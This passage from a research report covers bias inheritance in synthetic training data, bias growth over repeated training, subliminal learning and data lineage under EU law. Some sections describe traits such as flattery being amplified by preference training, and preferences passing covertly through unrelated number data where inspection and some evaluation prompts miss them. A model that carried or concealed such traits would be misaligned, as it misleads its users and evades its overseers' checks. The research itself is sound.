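| BERT, targeted | none | 1.6% |

Targeted text worked better for GPT-2, so it helps to know which bias needs correcting. BERT improved almost not at all, and its language ability tended to get worse where its bias fell. Both models were already old in 2024. GenderAlign, the preference set whose good answers came from GPT-3.5, is another attempt to reduce bias with synthetic text. Its results were also hard to separate from a general change in writing style.

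### How a model's bias enters the text it writes

A model can write text that is more lopsided than its training data, partly because of how it chooses words. Suppose a model writing about a nurse gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40%. If it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, its biographies will split 60:40. If it always picks the most likely word, every nurse will be a woman. Many systems fall in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, and the split becomes 69:31. *Data Feedback Loops*, a theoretical analysis, similarly ties the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

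Synthetic data can also pass on bias through its content. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that models over-represent the most common patterns in their training text and leave out rarer perspectives. A model trained on their output can exaggerate these biases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this process bias inheritance in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,600 biographies from six professions, replacing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the human-written ones with the model's own. Most of their prompts deliberately introduced bias, for instance by contrasting men with women, but a neutral prompt had no gender cues.

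With every prompt, the fine-tuned model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but usually raised men's more. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the generated text. With the neutral prompt, however, Llama had written more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions, including professor and software engineer, so a shortage of women can't explain why accuracy fell for women. The content of the biographies is the more likely cause, and a quota on the number of women would not have changed that content.

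GPT-4o mini moved the other way. In a larger test with 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Li and colleagues suspect that alignment training had already made the model favour women, as several models did in the hiring audits by Karvonen and Marks. If so, synthetic text passes on the current bias of the model that wrote it, even if that bias came from an attempt to make the model fair.

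### What happens over repeated rounds

Model-written text also ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. A small bias could then grow with each round of training. Suppose 60% of the biographies in a collection are about men and 40% are about women, a ratio of 1.5, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.2. After five rounds the ratio is 1.5 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 3.73, so about 79% of the biographies are about men and 21% are about women.

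The factor of 1.2 is invented, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured something comparable with political slant in *Bias Amplification*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each generation of the model then wrote the same number of articles to train the next, for ten generations. A classifier rated 53.7% of the articles as right-leaning at the start and 67.6% after six rounds, when the share levelled off. The ratio of right-leaning to other articles therefore grew by a factor of about 1.10 per round, which would turn 60:40 into 71:29 after five rounds.

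Even this rate may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 always pick the most likely word, the setting that exaggerates slant most. The articles also became repetitive and eventually incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not judge such text reliably. Slant also doesn't always grow in this direction. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), small models trained repeatedly on political tweets wrote more neutral ones over time, and their final slant varied with the base model.

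*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studied gender bias using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. In one version of the experiment, the model completed human-written biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. For the next round, the researchers either continued training the same model or restarted from an earlier one. The gap score in the table measures how unequally the model recognises men's and women's professions, with 0 as the ideal. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, random guessing gives a score of 25%.

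| Synthetic text and training | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed openings, same model continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Whole biographies, same model continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Completed openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Whole biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

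Repeated training on the human biographies alone left the gap at about 11 to 13, so the synthetic text seems to have widened it. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this conclusion, because the gap rose in all four versions while MMLU hardly moved from its starting score of 42.1%. Later rounds don't support it, because by round 5 the model in the top row had lost more than half of its lead over guessing. In the second row the gap shrank again, but only because the model had become so weak that it was guessing on MMLU and recognised fewer professions, and a model that guesses treats everyone equally. Not every measure of bias got worse, since the share of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs ended slightly below its starting point in the top row.

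Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less growth. They gave models of up to 70 billion parameters a trait such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained each generation on the previous one's output. When models learned from generated documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. It usually persisted or faded, and when it grew, the text tended to become incoherent.

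The conflict is smaller than it looks. Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model every round in these experiments. In the restarted runs with completed openings, the gender gap also jumped once and then fluctuated without a clear trend. Roe and colleagues also counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100. The 14-point rise in GPT-2's right-leaning articles would have missed that threshold. Their results are evidence against runaway growth, but they don't rule out a slow drift.

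Preference training was the exception. With DPO, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as better and the initial model's as worse. If the latest model flatters users more than the initial model did, each round rewards flattery, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only copies the existing amount. Traits grew reliably when the same model went through repeated rounds of this training, often while its answers stayed coherent. A company that keeps updating one model on users' preferences could produce a similar effect.

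### Real data, quotas and restarts

Keeping real text in the training data limits the drift. Suppose half of each round's training text in the invented example is the original 60:40 collection. After the first round, the model writes 64:36. Mixing this equally with the original gives 62:38, which the next model turns into 66:34. After five rounds the split is 68:32 instead of 79:21, and it hardly changes after that because half the training text is always 60:40.

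Wang and colleagues kept 10% of the real articles in every round, and after ten rounds the right-leaning share was 41.9%, closer to the one-third in the real articles than it had been at the start. Keeping all earlier training sets gave 42.7%. But when they began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with real articles included. They describe this as a failure to prevent bias from growing, and it is what one should expect, since every real article the model saw was centrist. Including real data pulls a model towards that data, so it helps only as far as the data is balanced. It also may not stop bias from growing. Li and colleagues used half real biographies in each of several rounds, and the gap between men's and women's recommended salaries still widened.

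Quotas set the proportions directly. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested them on image models, which can lose a group entirely. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, repeated training on generated images reduced the minority group's share to 0%, but with FairFace, another set of faces, the groups stayed balanced even as the images deteriorated. Their quota method draws more examples than it needs, labels each by group and category, and fills equal quotas where possible. To fill a batch of 100 from four categories, it might draw 125 examples and look for 25 of each. If it finds only 10 in one category, it fills the other 15 places at random.

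In a simpler set-up, where each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, quotas reduced unfairness on CelebA and two sets of coloured digits. They didn't help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups to fill the quotas. Developers working with text have an advantage here, since they can ask for the missing group by name in a prompt. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that filling a quota can mean reusing the few examples from a small group too often, which exposes that group to more of the model's errors.

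Restarting from an earlier model helps most with preference training, where it removed nearly all the growth that Roe and colleagues had seen. It helped less with the gender gap. Restarting protected the small Qwen model's general knowledge, but one of the two restarted versions ended with a wider gender gap than its counterpart that was not restarted.

Li and colleagues tried three further remedies: warning before each synthetic text that it might be biased, masking words that name a group, and adding a penalty during training when synthetic texts differed too much from real ones. Each helped with only some tasks. The warning worked well on simple gender tasks, and masking worked best when only 5% of the text was synthetic.

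A more basic limit is that filters check one text at a time, so they can miss a lopsided collection in which no single text is objectionable. If 79 of 100 biographies of engineers are about men, a filter for stereotypes could pass them all.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can even pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

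1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love something, such as owls.
2. It continues 30,000 random sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers, and 10,000 sequences remain.
3. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model, trains on these sequences without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

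The effect can be very large. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student gave Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. In Qwen, the effect was reversed for some animals, including elephants and dogs. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

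Reading the data doesn't reveal the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. The signal seems to be slight statistical patterns spread over thousands of sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

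The effect is strongest when teacher and student are the same model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student expressed the preference more than every control student did in 97% of runs with the same Pythia model, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same contrast for a skill, letter counting, in a much newer model. A copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved by up to 32.5 points after training on unrelated text from a teacher that had learned to count letters, while a student from the Nemotron family did not improve.

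The training method and the prompt matter too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues later produced it in Pythia with full training, so full training doesn't always prevent it. The finding about prompts is more useful. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. A developer who tests a model with a different prompt from the one in the finished product could therefore miss an inherited preference.

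*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the teacher's written reasoning did not reliably stop the transfer while preserving what the student was supposed to learn. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student's should reduce the risk, but it may not be enough when the synthetic data is prose, as debiasing data usually is. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between families through filtered natural-language text.

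These experiments implanted preferences for such things as animals and politicians, not prejudice against a social group, so it is still unclear how much ordinary bias passes from teacher to student this way. A developer could test for it with the same kind of control these studies used. The developer would train two copies of a model on texts written to the same instructions, one on texts from the usual teacher and the other on texts from a teacher with a different measured bias, and then run the same bias test on both using the product's own prompt.

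## What does data lineage contribute?

To correct a biased answer by changing the data, a developer first has to find out which data to change. Data lineage is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how, and which models used it. It helps a developer trace an answer to the text behind it, and it lets outsiders check what a model learned from. Keeping this record does not by itself change any answer.

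### From a biased answer to its source

Suppose a bank's staff use an assistant that retrieves passages from the bank's documents. An employee asks whether a 70-year-old customer would want the mobile app, and the assistant replies that people of that age can't manage it. The table shows imaginary lineage records for one retrieved document and for the chats the bank used to fine-tune the model.

| Field | Retrieved document | Fine-tuning data |
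|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff training leaflet | Customer service chats |
| Date | 2009 | 2021–2023 |
| Language | English | English |
| Licence | Internal use | Internal use |
| People represented | Customers over 65, as described by staff | Customers, 3% of them over 65 |
| Changes and filters | Scanned; summarised by a model in 2025 | Names and abusive messages removed |
| Models that used it | Staff assistant, through retrieval | Staff assistant, versions 3 and 4 |

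The assistant's log shows that the prompt contained a passage from the leaflet. To test whether the leaflet caused the answer, the bank asks the same question 20 times with the passage and 20 times without. If the claim appears 18 times with the passage and twice without, the leaflet is the main cause, and the bank can withdraw it the same day. The bank also has to withdraw a summary of the leaflet listed in the record, or the retriever may return that instead.

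If the claim still appears 17 times without the leaflet, another passage may support it, or the model may have learned it in training. Asking the question with no documents helps to distinguish the two. If training is the likely cause, the makeup of the chats may help explain the claim, since only 3% of the customers in them were over 65 according to the record. The bank could add chats with older customers who use the app, but it would have to fine-tune the model again to find out whether that helps.

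The bank can identify a retrieved document and remove it in minutes, but it can't remove a training text from a trained model, because the text's effect is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with the effects of the rest of the training data. It can only estimate that effect or retrain the model without the text. If the bank rents the model, it probably has no record of the original training data.

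### Datasheets and audits

Developers need to write down most of these details when they collect the data, because they are hard to reconstruct later. The usual format is a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In it, developers answer a fixed set of questions about why they made the dataset, what and whom it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. *Data and AI governance* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) recommends combining datasheets with version control, which keeps every earlier state of a dataset. A developer can then look up the exact version a model was trained on.

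The hardest thing to document is which people the data represents, because web pages rarely state this. Software can supply some of the information. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels which groups a Common Crawl text mentions and how favourably it describes them. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) provides labels for culture, language and region. Automatic labels can be wrong, as those from the dialect program used on C4 often were, so a lineage record should also name the tool that produced them.

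The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, reconstructs missing records for public datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. A larger audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets in 608 languages, made by 659 organisations in 67 countries. The researchers often had to follow a chain of websites, code repositories and papers to reach the original source.

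| Finding | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content from North American and European organisations | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| Content from African and South American organisations | under 0.2% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Concentration by country (Gini coefficient) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Datasets with no stated licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that every country contributed equally, and a value close to 1 means that almost everything came from a few countries. The number of countries and languages has grown every year, but the concentration by country has not changed significantly since 2013. Concentration by language hasn't improved on most measures either.

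These figures describe who makes the data rather than whom it is about. Longpre and colleagues assigned each dataset to the country where its maker is headquartered, so a Swahili dataset from an American university counts as American. The text figures cover only public datasets for fine-tuning and similar later training, not the web pages that models first train on.

The audit also shows how easily records are lost. Datasets whose licence conflicts with the terms of their sources contain 79% of the text. Longpre and colleagues explain that people repackage datasets into new collections without passing on the documentation. Notes about which groups a dataset covers could be lost in the same way.

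### What a text match proves

If a model's full training data is available, a program can search it for the words of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The training data of the largest, OLMo 2 32B, holds 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds:

1. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
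2. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.

In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the program finds a web page with the same words. The match proves that this wording was in the training data, but not that the model learned the fact from that page. Many other pages may contain the same fact in other words, and the model might have given the same answer without this one. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause, or as evidence that the answer is true.

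The absence of a match doesn't rule out a document as the source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first for longer code excerpts after their variables have been renamed. A paraphrased stereotype would cause the same problem.

Stereotypes are probably harder to trace this way than quotations. They tend to use common words, which the second step is likely to drop, and when a phrase occurs on thousands of pages, the method returns only ten of them. Many biased answers also contain no distinctive phrase to search for, such as when a model mostly names men when asked about famous athletes.

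### Estimating influence

Influence functions try to measure cause instead of similarity. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one training text and trained the model again. In simplified form:

influence = (gradient of the answer) × (curvature correction) × (gradient of the training text)

A text's gradient lists how much the model's error on that text changes when each parameter changes slightly. If an answer and a training text have similar gradients, learning the text also made the answer more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters and the answer's gradient is (1, 2). A text with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and a text with gradient (2, −1) has an influence of 1×2 − 2×1 = 0. These figures leave out the correction for how parameters act together, which researchers have to approximate because large models have billions of parameters.

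*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) was an early use of the idea. It studied gender bias in word vectors trained on *New York Times* articles and identified the articles that did most to link men with science and women with the arts. Most of them described the work of male engineers and scientists, while many of those that weakened the link were interviews with female doctors or scientists. An article can therefore strengthen a bias without being prejudiced or wrong. Adding more articles about women in science would be a better fix here than deleting accurate ones about men.

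The method is less dependable for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that support certain facts, such as those that mention both Paris and France. They then used influence functions to trace the facts that only the fully trained model knew back to training sentences. At best, 35% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both names. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one. Sentences with only one name may also have helped the model learn the fact, so they are not necessarily errors. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead people to blame or delete the wrong data.

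Their experiment also shows how widely a model's knowledge can be spread across its training text. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. When the researchers removed the supporting sentences and retrained the model, it lost only 261 of those facts. It may have guessed some of the others, and the filter may have missed some supporting sentences. But a common stereotype probably has even more sources than a fact about a city, so removing a handful of traced texts is unlikely to erase it.

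Tracing may work better for choosing which texts to rewrite than for choosing which to delete or reweight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) responded that a question had no known answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in the same examples, 2.5% of the data, changed the models' behaviour much more, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The experiment didn't cover social bias, but responding that a question has no known answer is close to what is scored as correct on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

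### Evidence that lineage makes answers fairer

No experiment seems to have tested whether keeping lineage records makes a language model's answers fairer. The experiments on influence come closest, but they test ways of tracing and changing data rather than the value of keeping records. A direct test would give several teams the same biased system, let only half of them see its lineage records, and compare the bias and accuracy of the repaired systems.

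For now, the main reasons to record lineage are diagnosis and accountability. Without records, the bank in the example might respond by adding a prompt against age stereotypes, which could make the assistant evasive and would leave the leaflet in place for the next system. Records also give a regulator or rejected applicant something to check when a company says it examined its data.

### What European law requires

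The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to document the origin and preparation of the training, validation and testing data. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

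These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 10 doesn't mention retrieval, so it is unclear whether a company must examine a corpus used only for retrieval.

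Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty under Article 53 to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The postponement doesn't affect this duty, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The summary covers the main sources and collections rather than individual documents, so it can show that a model was trained mostly on English web pages but can't be used to trace a single answer.

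### Records of sensitive traits

Examining data for bias can conflict with privacy. To find out whether a bank's past decisions disadvantaged a religious minority, someone has to know which applicants belonged to it, and a file with that information could leak or be used to discriminate against them. Search tools can also threaten privacy. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can make personal information in training data easier to find.

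The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The 2026 amendment extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to companies that use those systems, and to other AI systems and models. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the permission narrow, with robust safeguards.

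Defenders of lineage can also reply that most records don't need to identify anyone. The bank can find a gap in its chats just by recording that 3% came from customers over 65. Totals can still expose people in very small groups, so the bank may have to merge categories. Paired audits with invented applicants don't need real people's data either. Sensitive labels are hardest to avoid when an audit examines how a company treated real people. Nobody can repeat the audit once the company deletes those labels, so it should keep the group totals and a description of the method.
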